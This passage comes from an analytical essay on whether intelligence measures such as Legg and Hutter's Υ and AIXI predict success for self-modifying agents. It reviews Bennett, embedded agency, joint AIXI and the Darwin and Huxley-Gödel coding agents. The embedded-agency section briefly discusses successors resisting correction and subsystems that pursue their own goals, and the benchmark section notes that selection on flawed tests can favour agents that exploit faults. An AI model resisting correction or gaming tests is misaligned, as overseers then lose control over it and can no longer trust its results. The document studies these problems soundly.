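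Ruling out such machines as unnatural would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with only a few extra bits, but then one has to choose the reference machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude the bad machines. With the settings in the example above, a dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the original. The number of extra bits the original needs to simulate the dogmatic machine depends mainly on the length of the favoured policy's description, so it may also be small if the policy is simple.

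An assessor could fix the reference machine before testing a lineage. The scores would then be consistent, and nobody could choose the machine to suit the result. But a claim that intelligence had grown would still be relative to the machine chosen.

### Bennett's charge of computational dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes this result to a mistake about software. Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that interact through the pineal gland. Bennett thinks AI researchers repeat his mistake by treating a program as a mind that acts on the world through hardware. He writes the arrangement as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter that runs it and f₃ the world in which it pursues goals. Success depends on f₂(f₁), so he concludes that any claim about the intelligence of f₁ alone is subjective.

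Suppose a program outputs 0 whenever the lamp is green. One computer connects 0 to the left button and another connects it to the right. If only the left button gives a reward, the same program receives 1 on the first computer and nothing on the second.

This is a good point about programs, but Leike and Hutter's result is about the weights given to environments. In Υ, the reference machine sets these weights. It doesn't run the agent or carry out its actions. Rankings would depend on the weights even if every agent ran on identical hardware, and agreeing on the weights wouldn't make the crossed wires irrelevant. Bennett's formula, which he presents as an informal analogy, hides this difference.

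The two problems also need different remedies. Scoring a program together with a particular computer, as Russell and Subramanian do, deals with the wiring but leaves the weights unsettled. Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), argues that hardware is just another layer, which physics interprets, and that there is no way to know where the stack of layers ends. But all real computers obey the same physics, so an assessor can still compare one computer and its program with another.

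### Weak policies and Bennett's upper limit

Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that an objective account has to begin with the environment instead of the agent. His alternative assumes only that things exist and that the environment has at least one state. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. A physical system can express only some facts, which form its vocabulary. A statement is a set of facts from that vocabulary that can all be true together. A task consists of inputs and the correct ways of completing them. A policy is a statement that restricts how the system completes an input, and it is correct if it allows exactly the correct completions.

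In a simple case, the vocabulary has four facts: the lamp is green, the lamp is red, left is pressed, and right is pressed. A system has seen one example, in which the lamp was green and pressing left was correct. Two policies fit the example, "left is pressed" and "the lamp is green and left is pressed". Bennett measures a policy's weakness by counting the statements that include it. The shorter policy has a weakness of 3 because three statements include it: left alone, left with green, and left with red. The longer policy has a weakness of 1 because only the policy itself counts. If the full task is to press left whatever the colour, only the shorter, weaker policy generalises to it.

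Bennett equates intelligence with generalising from few examples. If all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest correct policy gives the best chance of success. The vocabulary also limits what a system can learn. If the task were to press left on green and right on red, the system could not form a correct policy from these four facts, but it could if the fact "the button matches the colour" were added.

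At his upper limit, the most intelligent system for a given task has a vocabulary that maximises the gap in weakness between the weakest and strongest correct policies, and uses the weakest of them. In the example, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. The gap is largest when the vocabulary contains every fact, which is impossible in practice. A world with only 300 states has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, facts. Physical systems have finite vocabularies, and a very large one could make tasks intractable. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than researchers have theorised.

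The limit does not support the first half of that conclusion. Bennett doesn't estimate how far below the limit people are, so there might be room for machines that generalise far better than any human. The limit also doesn't restrict how fast a machine thinks or how many copies of it run.

The claim to objectivity is debatable too. If we add the fact "left is pressed hard" to the vocabulary, the weakness of "left is pressed" rises from 3 to 6, while that of "right is pressed" stays at 3. Weakness therefore depends on the vocabulary, much as simplicity depends on the reference machine. Bennett can reply that a computer's vocabulary is a physical fact about it, whereas an assessor picks the reference machine. But treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights. He argues that any other choice would imply that the environment prefers some goals, yet an assessor who cares about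 the tasks machines will face has good reason to weight them differently.

The experimental evidence comes from binary arithmetic. The thesis states that preferring weak policies generalised at 110–500% of the rate of preferring simple ones, or 1.1 to 5 times as often. Bennett's survey *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) instead describes a 110–500% improvement, which would be 2.1 to 6 times as often. Both ranges favour weak policies, but only on a narrow set of problems.

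The thesis also explains why simplicity tends to accompany generalisation. In theory the two need not be correlated, because any policy can take an equally simple form in some vocabulary. But a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Bennett argues that processes that favour generalisation, such as natural selection, will therefore tend to give weak policies simple forms. This partly justifies Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments as a rule of thumb.

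Bennett's theory is useful for assessing the premise because it considers hardware. A machine that rewrites only its software leaves the lower layers unchanged, and he argues that organisms adapt better than artificial systems because their adaptation reaches further down, to individual cells. This is a reason to expect that rewriting software alone will run into limits, though a lineage that designed its own computers could go further. The theory also provides a way to compare two machines on the same task, by how weak a correct policy each one's vocabulary allows. It doesn't combine the results for different tasks into one score or address whether machines that generalise better also design better successors.

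Bennett's argument seems to have drawn little published criticism. The paper on computational dualism won an award at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The thesis quotes two anonymous examiners, who praise its originality, but the quoted passages don't discuss his conclusion about safety.

### Intelligence before there is an agent

Bennett drops the line between agent and environment but still starts with given tasks. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, drop the tasks too. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition assumes a finished agent with a clear boundary and a goal, although real agents and their goals form gradually. They want to ask what it means to become intelligent before asking what it means to be intelligent, and they include in intelligence the self-organisation that forms the boundary and determines what counts as a problem.

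They also point out that in the usual model, the agent learns while the environment only reveals what it was already like. That model fits poorly when the environment includes other agents and everyone's goals develop through their interaction. A lineage of machines that work together, compete and build each other could easily be such a case.

Weinbaum and Veitas accept that a concept is harder to formalise with fewer assumptions, and that nobody will ever be able to speak clearly about open-ended intelligence. Scoring requires something to score and a standard of success, and the process they describe starts with neither.

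Suppose 1,000 programs share a computer cluster and can exchange messages. At first they work separately, and each solves 5% of a set of test problems. Over several weeks they form ten teams. Each team solves 40% of the problems, and together the teams solve 60% by pooling their answers. No program's code has changed. If each program is an agent, nothing may have improved, since a program taken out of its team might still solve only 5%. If each team is an agent, ten new agents have appeared. If the whole cluster is one agent, its score may have risen a lot, depending on how many problems the programs could have solved by pooling their answers at the start.

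An assessor can get a score by deciding in advance that the cluster is the agent and that the test problems define success. This is often sensible, and the score would reflect growth that a score for individual programs would miss. But it measures how well the teams solve problems someone else chose. If the teams also changed which problems they tried to solve, that change would affect the score only by raising or lowering their results on the original set.

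## Check whether a high score predicts success for an agent that can be altered

Someone who accepts all these objections might still use Υ as an indicator. A driving test leaves out most of what happens on roads, yet people who pass it probably drive better than people who fail. Similarly, a high Υ might predict success for machines whose code other things can alter, although it doesn't measure their performance in that situation. AIXI has the highest Υ, so it is the natural agent to check.

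### An anvil over the computer

No real computer can run AIXI, but suppose one did and controlled a robot arm in the same room. An anvil hangs over the computer, and AIXI watches the room through a camera. AIXI can learn that a falling anvil would crush the arm, because the arm is part of the environment. It can also see the computer and predict that the anvil would flatten it. The anvil problem is that AIXI has no hypothesis in which flattening the computer stops AIXI from choosing actions.

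Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. Even a program that simulated every atom in the room would set the voltage on the wire to the arm from AIXI's next action, not from the simulated computer. After the simulated anvil flattened that computer, the wire would still carry well-chosen signals. AIXI would therefore see a reason to protect the arm but not the computer. Like the rover that drove over the rocks, AIXI plans as if it will keep working normally.

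A defender of AIXI can reply that its hypotheses include programs in which its actions stop having any effect after some event. In one of them, AIXI controls the arm until the anvil falls, and the arm hangs limp from then on. For planning, this hypothesis is as useful as knowing that the anvil destroys the computer. But before the anvil falls, the program fits the history only as well as the same program without the anvil clause, so their relative weights depend only on their lengths.

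Suppose cutting the anvil's rope brings an extra reward of 0.01, and AIXI can earn another 0.5 afterwards if the arm still obeys it. If the extra clause takes 10 bits, AIXI gives it a probability of about 0.1%. The expected loss is then 0.0005, which is less than the extra reward, so AIXI cuts the rope. If the clause takes 5 bits, the probability is about 3%, the expected loss is 0.015, and AIXI leaves the rope alone. Nobody has worked out how many bits the clause takes, and the number depends on the reference machine.

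Watching anvils crush other computers would help AIXI only if it connected those computers with itself. The obvious way is through the hypothesis that the computer in the room chooses AIXI's actions, but AIXI cannot represent this hypothesis exactly. AIXI is uncomputable, so a computer inside a hypothesis can only approximate its choices, and each wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis. A closer approximation may need a longer program, to which AIXI gives less weight.

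A high Υ does not require an agent to know that it has a computer to protect. Designers could keep AIXI away from fatal accidents while it learned from minor ones, such as overheating that makes the arm misbehave for a minute, but this training would work because people knew in advance that the computer needed protection. In AIXI's defence, irreversible mistakes are a problem for every agent. If the left button is fatal in one environment and the right button in another, no agent can be safe in both without a warning.

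### A trade that requires a change of code

A game in Botworld, a simulated grid world, shows the failure more clearly. Robots in Botworld run programs stored in registers that other robots can read. A robot starts in its home square with goods worth $1. A trader with goods worth $100 stands in the next square. The game lasts five steps, and the robot's score is the value of all goods that robots hold in the home square at the end.

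The trader is willing to swap, but it cannot simulate a large program to check that the robot will keep its side of the bargain. So it reads the first eight registers of the robot's machine and drops its goods only if they contain simple code that is bound to drop the robot's goods at the third step and do nothing else. The robot wins by moving next to the trader, loading this code, dropping its $1, picking up the $100 and going home. A short script written for this game can do all of this.

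AIXI(t,l), the computable version of AIXI, cannot do this, because it only writes its chosen action into the robot's output register and leaves the registers that hold its program unchanged. Even if it played the game a million times, kept its memory between games and learned everything about the trader, it would never get more than its own $1. AIXI itself would do no better in a Botworld with uncomputable machines. The script gets a hundred times as much in this game, although its Υ is far lower because it would do badly in almost every environment that Υ includes.

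The problem can also arise when nobody reads the agent's code. In a second game, a robot and its partner each get 2 if both cooperate, and each get 1 if the partner defects. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, who then gets 0, but working out how takes a lot of computing. Computing produces heat, so a cautious partner defects whenever the robot warms up. A robot running a simple program that always cooperates stays cool and gets 2. A robot running AIXI(t,l) is always hot, because AIXI(t,l) runs through an enormous number of programs before every action, so its partner defects and it gets 1.

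One reply is that AIXI(t,l) could make its temperature uninformative by always being hot but exploiting its partner in only 20% of rounds. A partner that keeps cooperating would then average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is better than the 1 it would get by defecting, and the robot would average 2.2. This would work against a partner that weighs its options, but not against one committed to defecting whenever it detects heat.

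Another reply is that the trading game is unfair because the trader looks at the code. Orseau and Ring's theorem shows that for any agent, some environment will punish it, but this trader doesn't single out any agent. It pays any machine that can show the required code. Critics also point out that people would do badly in these games, since nobody can rewrite their own brain or stop it from giving off heat. That is a good reason not to call AIXI stupid for losing, but it doesn't make AIXI's score a better guide to how machines will perform when their code is accessible.

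In the most interesting replies, someone connects AIXI(t,l)'s output to the registers that hold its program. It can then write the trader's code, but after its first rewrite it may no longer be AIXI(t,l), in which case the theorems about AIXI(t,l) no longer apply. It would also probably break itself by experimenting with the registers before it had learned what they did.

A safer design runs AIXI(t,l) as a protected program inside a larger one and treats each output of AIXI(t,l) as a complete new program for the robot. The larger program stores a backup of AIXI(t,l), runs the new program in a language that guarantees it will finish, and then restores the backup. AIXI(t,l) could then load the trader's code for a few steps and return afterwards, provided the backup stayed out of the first eight registers. This seems to counter the claim that no robot running AIXI(t,l) can win. However, the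 environment might still damage the backup, and AIXI(t,l) would not account for its dependence on that backup.

The design also shows why Υ is a poor guide here. The same AIXI(t,l), with the same score, ends up with $1 in one robot and could end up with $100 in another, depending on how the designers connected it to its own registers. Υ does not include those connections.

People devised both games to expose a weakness, so the games don't show how often real machines would meet such situations. Υ might accurately predict the performance of a machine that never has to change or protect its code. But the exceptions are the relevant cases for the self-improvement premise, which is about machines that do change their code.

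### What an embedded agent has to cope with

*Embedded Agency* describes these failures as parts of a larger problem. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as a single unchanging atom. Emmy is smaller than her world, is made of the same materials as it, and can alter her own parts. *Embedded Agency* describes agents like Alexei and AIXI as larger than their environment, and calls them "dualistic" because they stand outside it.

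"Embedded Agency" divides the problems facing Emmy, its example of an agent that is part of its environment, into four overlapping subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. AIXI solves none of them, yet it has the highest possible score on Υ, Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

Decision theory is difficult for Emmy because her choice is part of the world she reasons about, and she may be able to deduce it in advance. Suppose a machine can take $5 or $10. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

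With enough time, the machine takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If P has a proof, the machine finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the machine does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The machine's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. More computing time does not correct the error, because the machine's choice makes P true.

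The same argument works if "take the $5" means "keep the present program" and "take the $10" means "install a better one". A machine that chose this way could keep inferior code forever because it had a valid proof that installing the better code would earn nothing. Methods based on probability have a related problem. A machine that is certain it will not install the new code gives installation a probability of 0, so calculating what would follow from installation requires dividing by 0.

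The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can model a world that is too big to describe in full. AIXI's learning guarantees require the true environment to be among its hypotheses. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis, so these guarantees do not apply to her. A machine planning to rewrite itself also needs a usable model of the new version, which may be larger than the machine itself.

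Robust delegation covers the relationship between an agent and a more intelligent successor. The first agent decides exactly what to build, but the successor is far better at achieving its goals afterwards. *Embedded Agency* treats learning, self-improvement and building a powerful tool as versions of this situation. The first agent has to be able to trust the successor's reasoning. The successor has to learn the goals of the first agent, which is easy to manipulate and may describe the world in the wrong terms. It also has to let the first agent correct it, although correction will often interfere with its current goals.

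Subsystem alignment is the same problem inside a single agent. Suppose an agent that wants to save the world creates a subsystem to make money. That subsystem may propose plans that earn a lot but ruin the world. The agent might also create such a subsystem by accident, since a search through many possible programs can find one that pursues its own goal. A self-improving machine would have to do such a search to find better code.

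### Predicting actions together with percepts

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts (observations and rewards) and take actions as given. The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to predict actions and percepts by the same rules. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, and point out that people had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

Joint AIXI treats the history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Its hypotheses are all the distributions over such sequences whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. To predict the next percept after history h and action a, joint AIXI gives hypothesis ν a weight proportional to

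w(ν) × ν(h, a),

where w(ν) is the initial weight and ν(h, a) is the probability that ν gives to the entire sequence, including the agent's own actions. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts change the weights.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely after some history. Under the first, the agent presses the left of two buttons with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whichever it presses. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1 and gets 0 either way. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 from either button. Joint AIXI uses a form of evidential decision theory. It counts its choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so it expects 0.9 after pressing left and 0.1 after pressing right. It therefore presses left, although its choice doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

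Wyeth and Hutter's negative results concern a simple environment in which actions are 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that the universal distribution never settles on predicting the copies in some sequences where every second bit copies the one before it. For some endless series of actions, joint AIXI's model therefore gives the correct rewards so far a probability that falls towards 0.

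AIXI's own model cannot fail in this way. If it gives the copying environment an initial weight of 1/1,024, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below 1/1,024, which limits how often it can be badly wrong. Joint AIXI's model has no such lower bound. If it repeatedly gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.9, the product falls below 1/1,000 after 66 steps. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that joint AIXI's model does not *dominate* AIXI's, meaning that for any fixed positive fraction, joint AIXI's model gives some history less than that fraction of the probability AIXI's model gives it. They conjecture that AIXI's model does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

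Normalising the universal distribution is a small correction that removes part of the problem. The distribution assigns some probability to the sequence ending. For example, it might give 0.6 to the next bit being 1, 0.2 to its being 0 and 0.2 to there being no next bit. Normalising divides the first two numbers by their sum, giving 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, after normalisation, the model eventually predicts the percepts of any computable environment that doesn't involve chance, whatever actions the agent takes. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

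The failures are worst cases. The action sequences involved are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce them, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments. The results still show that predicting one's own actions is harder than it looks, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

Wyeth and Hutter are more enthusiastic about reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI devised. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include machines as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program that makes random choices can approximate it increasingly well over time. Their main reservation is that its computing power is unlimited, so it is unclear how it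 treats recursive self-improvement. Faster code, for example, would not help an agent that already computes everything instantly.

Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI are agent designs, not measures. One could turn joint AIXI's model into a measure by scoring each policy by its expected reward under the model. Joint AIXI would then get the highest score by definition, as AIXI does under Υ. But the score would still apply to one fixed policy that nothing can overwrite, so, as with Υ, a high score would not predict success for an agent that can be altered.

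### Agents that expect their own behaviour

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same idea and aims for an agent whose hypotheses include the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, a distribution that generates both actions and percepts. The agent combines its universes into a weighted mixture, ρ, and updates the weights using both actions and percepts. The mixture contains a self-model, which predicts the next action from the history, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept from the history and the action. The agent follows the policy that gets the most reward according to the environment model.

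The paper's central guarantee requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must dominate the true universe, which consists of the actual environment and the agent's actual policy. If it does, the agent's predictions of all future actions and percepts almost certainly converge to the true probabilities. The agent ends up correctly predicting itself and any other agents that are predicting it. This holds even if the world changes, because a universe can describe how other agents will learn.

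A grain of truth is hard to ensure because an agent's beliefs and its policy depend on each other. Suppose two agents each expect the other to follow policy A or B. The best reply given those beliefs may be a policy C, which neither had considered. If the agents add C to their lists, their beliefs change, and the best reply may become D. The paper solves this with a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult the predictor itself, and it proves that such a predictor exists. The hypotheses also include all computable universes.

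Agents of this kind can cooperate where AIXI would not. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. An agent that regards its opponent's move as independent of its own always expects 1 more from defecting than from cooperating. But an agent that believes a similar opponent will make the same move with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. The paper argues that such beliefs are reasonable because similar agents are common. For example, several AI systems may come from the same base model, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

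One of the paper's agent designs comes close to self-improvement. The agent plans only a few steps ahead and uses its self-model to estimate the reward it will get after that. If it plans three steps ahead, the self-model gradually learns to predict the behaviour of a three-step planner. Adding three steps of planning to those predictions has the effect of planning six steps ahead, which the self-model then learns to predict. Under further assumptions, the agent converges to planning ahead without limit. Its code stays the same throughout, so by the definitions in the first section this is learning and not self-modification. The process also has an endpoint, because the agent cannot do better than the best plan its model allows.

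The paper explicitly leaves out policies that the agent or its environment modifies, but its concept of a universe could still describe them. It could include the engineer who installs better code at step 1,001, whom Υ could not represent. Two universes can share the same first 1,000 steps and then assign different probabilities to the machine's actions. Suppose the machine always earns 0.4 per step in the first universe, but 0.8 per step in the second once the engineer has installed the new code. The paper defines a value for every universe from any history onward, scaled so that a constant reward of 0.8 has a value of 0.8. From step 1,001, the two universes therefore have values of 0.4 and 0.8.

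A changing machine could have these values, but each value describes a whole universe. The value of 0.8 depends on the machine, the engineer and everything else that affected the rewards. Measuring how much of it was due to the new code would require replacing only the code while holding the rest of the universe fixed, and the framework gives no rule for doing that. The framework does contribute a better agent and a more flexible way to describe what happens to an agent.

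### An agent as a pattern in a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) does offer a score. It starts from the idea that the world is always bigger than the agent, so an agent cannot learn one final solution and has to keep adapting. Its environments can carry out any computation, and every part follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. An agent is a finite region of such an environment, with cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. The environment computes the agent's next state along with everything else.

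They measure *interactivity*, the amount of complexity in an agent's future behaviour that its past behaviour explains. Behaviour means the sequence of inputs and outputs. If b is the agent's behaviour over the next T steps, its interactivity is

K(b) − K(b | past).

K(b) is the Kolmogorov complexity of b, and K(b | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces b given the past behaviour as input. Lewandowski and colleagues use the environment itself as the reference machine. This is a natural choice for an agent that the environment runs, but it means that agents in different environments are scored relative to different machines.

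The table gives made-up figures for four agents over 1,000 steps, counting only their outputs.

| Next 1,000 outputs | Bits needed | Bits needed given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Fresh coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Choices based on past experience | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| A replay of 1,000 old coin tosses | 1,000 | 20 | **980** |

Interactivity correctly gives low scores to monotonous and random behaviour, but it gives the highest score to an agent that plays back a recording of noise. The score depends on how much of an agent's past behaviour shows up in its future behaviour, so an agent can score high by memory alone.

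The measure does better than Υ on some of the four questions. It gives the same agent a separate score at each point in its life, so an assessor can compare the agent before and after a change. It also has no overall ceiling. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity has upper and lower bounds that depend on its capacity, the size of its internal state, so a lineage that kept acquiring memory could keep raising its score.

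The model's treatment of outside changes is less satisfactory. Everything that affects the internal state arrives through the input cells surrounding it, so an engineer's new code would have to arrive the same way, as a very unusual input. The model can describe what happens next, but it applies the same update rule to the reprogramming as to ordinary learning.

No agent can calculate its own interactivity exactly, so Lewandowski and colleagues also define a practical version. They compare two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one that stops learning at the start of the test and one that continues. The score is the total squared error of the frozen predictor minus that of the learning one. If the frozen predictor's squared error is 0.5 per step and the learning one's is 0.2, the score over ten steps is 3. An agent whose predictor never changes scores 0. The replayed noise would also score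 close to 0 once the predictor had learned the recording.

They tested this version on agents that observe only their own actions. Each agent had a deep network that chose actions and a linear predictor. Networks with ReLU units, which can represent complicated functions, soon lost their interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which can represent only linear functions, stayed interactive and produced wave-like actions that a fixed predictor could follow briefly and a learning predictor could follow for longer. Widening the linear networks helped slightly, and deepening them helped a lot.

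Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that if an agent sustains a certain level of interactivity, it could learn any behaviour that needs no more than that level, including behaviour that earns high reward. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because it included no outside world and no task. They also did not test whether agents with more interactivity write better code or build better successors.

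## Measure real systems across generations

Researchers can test whether better agents build better successors by studying coding agents that edit their own code. These agents combine a language model with ordinary software that gives the model tools and instructions. AI companies have also begun publishing figures on how much their models contribute to developing the next ones. Both kinds of measurement apply to a lineage or an organisation, whereas Υ applies to a single agent facing an environment.

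Anyone who measures improvement this way has to choose what counts as the system, which outcome to score, and how many generations to cover. Suppose a company's coding agent solves 40% of a set of test tasks. It rewrites its tools repeatedly, and its score rises to 50%, then to 52%, where it stays. Meanwhile, the company's engineers use it to help train a new language model, and an agent with that model solves 70%. Improvement has stopped if the system is the software around the first language model, but it continues if the system is the whole company. An observer who stopped after the first rewrite would have seen a gain of 10 points and missed both the plateau and the later rise to 70%. These percentages also don't measure other outcomes that might matter, such as how long the company takes to train its next model.

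### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests on programming tasks.

Their system starts with one agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. At each of 80 steps, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a child. The system then tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. The best agent on one benchmark has two such drops in score in its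 ancestry.

That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems from open-source Python projects. The first agent solved 20.0% of the test problems, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38% during the Polyglot run, but the system tested agents on only 50 tasks. The 30.7% from the full benchmark is the better estimate, because picking the top scorer on a small test favours lucky agents.

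The successful changes were mostly ones a human engineer might have made. For example, agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best attempt. Several attempts probably use more computing than one, so part of the gain might disappear if every agent had the same computing budget per task.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, and scores rose early, then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, so a bad change made further progress harder. The full system did better than both. Its advantage over the first control matters more for the link question, because it suggests that the modified agents were better at modifying agents than the original was.

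Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not retrain their language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run) or change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. People also chose the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training code, but acknowledge that the current one is limited by its language model.

Another test shows how hard it is to separate the agent's code from that model. Zhang and colleagues gave the first agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run each a different language model.

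| Language model | First agent's code | Best agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | **23.0%** | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | **59.5%** |

The new code helped with both models, so the improvements were not specific to the model that wrote them. But o3-mini scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the old code and lower with the new code. How much a rewrite helps therefore depends on the model running it, and each score measures the code and model together.

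SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its credibility since then. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. These flaws probably don't explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, because both agents used the same language model and the score on Polyglot rose too. But they make it harder to tell how much skill a score of 50% represents, and selection on faulty tests may favour agents that happen to suit the faults.

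### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that an agent's own score poorly predicts what its descendants will achieve.

They call an agent together with all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. An agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the score they expect the best member of its clade to have when the search ends:

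CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where a′ runs over the clade of agent a, and U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. This is the form the definition takes if the system correctly picks the best agent at the end. Nobody can know the CMP in advance, so their system estimates it by dividing the number of tests that the clade has passed so far by the number it has taken.

A small family tree shows how measuring across generations differs from scoring an agent on its own. Agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has taken ten tests.

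| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6 of 10 (60%)** | 5 of 10, 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10, 8 of 10 | **18 of 30 (60%)** |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, because A has the higher score and both have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, though its choice is partly random. The machine also gives more tests to agents that are doing well. If B's better child passed 16 of 20 further tests, the estimate for B would rise to 34 of 50, or 68%, closer to that child's own 80%.

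To check the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues used finished family trees to compare predictions for each agent with the score of its best descendant. They left out the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the estimate would include part of the answer. In the example, this leaves A's weaker child, which scored 40%, and B's weaker child, which scored 60%. These scores correctly predict that B's best child beats A's, although A itself scored higher than B.

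The table gives the correlations, with each prediction weighted by the number of tests behind it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar system, SICA, as a coding agent that edits its own full codebase.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's performance (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's performance (Darwin) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
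| Clade estimate (Huxley) | **0.78** | **0.63** |

The squared correlations in the first two rows imply that an agent's own performance explains only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. Without the weights, the clade estimate's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA, but larger on Polyglot.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent's own score. The clade estimate uses some descendants to predict others, so it works only once an agent has descendants, while the agent's own score is available as soon as someone tests the agent. Scores from a few dozen tasks are also noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. The connection between coding skill and self-improvement may therefore be stronger than in these figures.

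The Huxley machine also produced slightly better agents. Both machines started from 40% on the 60 tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7%, two tasks more than the Darwin machine's best, which solved 53.3%. The difference in computing time was clearer. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours against 1,231, partly because it runs tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 problems, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score on related problems not used in the run also rose, from 34.8% to 40.1%, so the agent had not merely adapted to the benchmark.

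The fourth question is whether a higher score implies a greater ability to make better successors. For coding agents, these results give a weak yes. In Chalmers's notation, G′ tends to rise with G, but many agents with a high G have disappointing descendants. The results do not show whether G′ rises in proportion to G.

CMP is awkward for tracking growth, although it looks like a direct measure of G′. In a finished tree, a parent's descendants include all of its child's descendants, so the parent's best descendant always scores at least as high as the child's, and CMP could never show that a child is better than its parent at producing successors. CMP also depends on how many modifications remain and how the system chooses parents, so an agent created near the end has little chance to produce high-scoring descendants. It would be fairer to start separate searches from the parent and the child,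 allow each the same number of modifications, and compare the agents they end with.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could act exactly as a Gödel machine would. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs uses no resources. This is a good reason to use CMP to guide a search, but the original Gödel machine does not meet the last two assumptions, because it has only one life and must use resources to find every proof.

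### Letting the improvement process change

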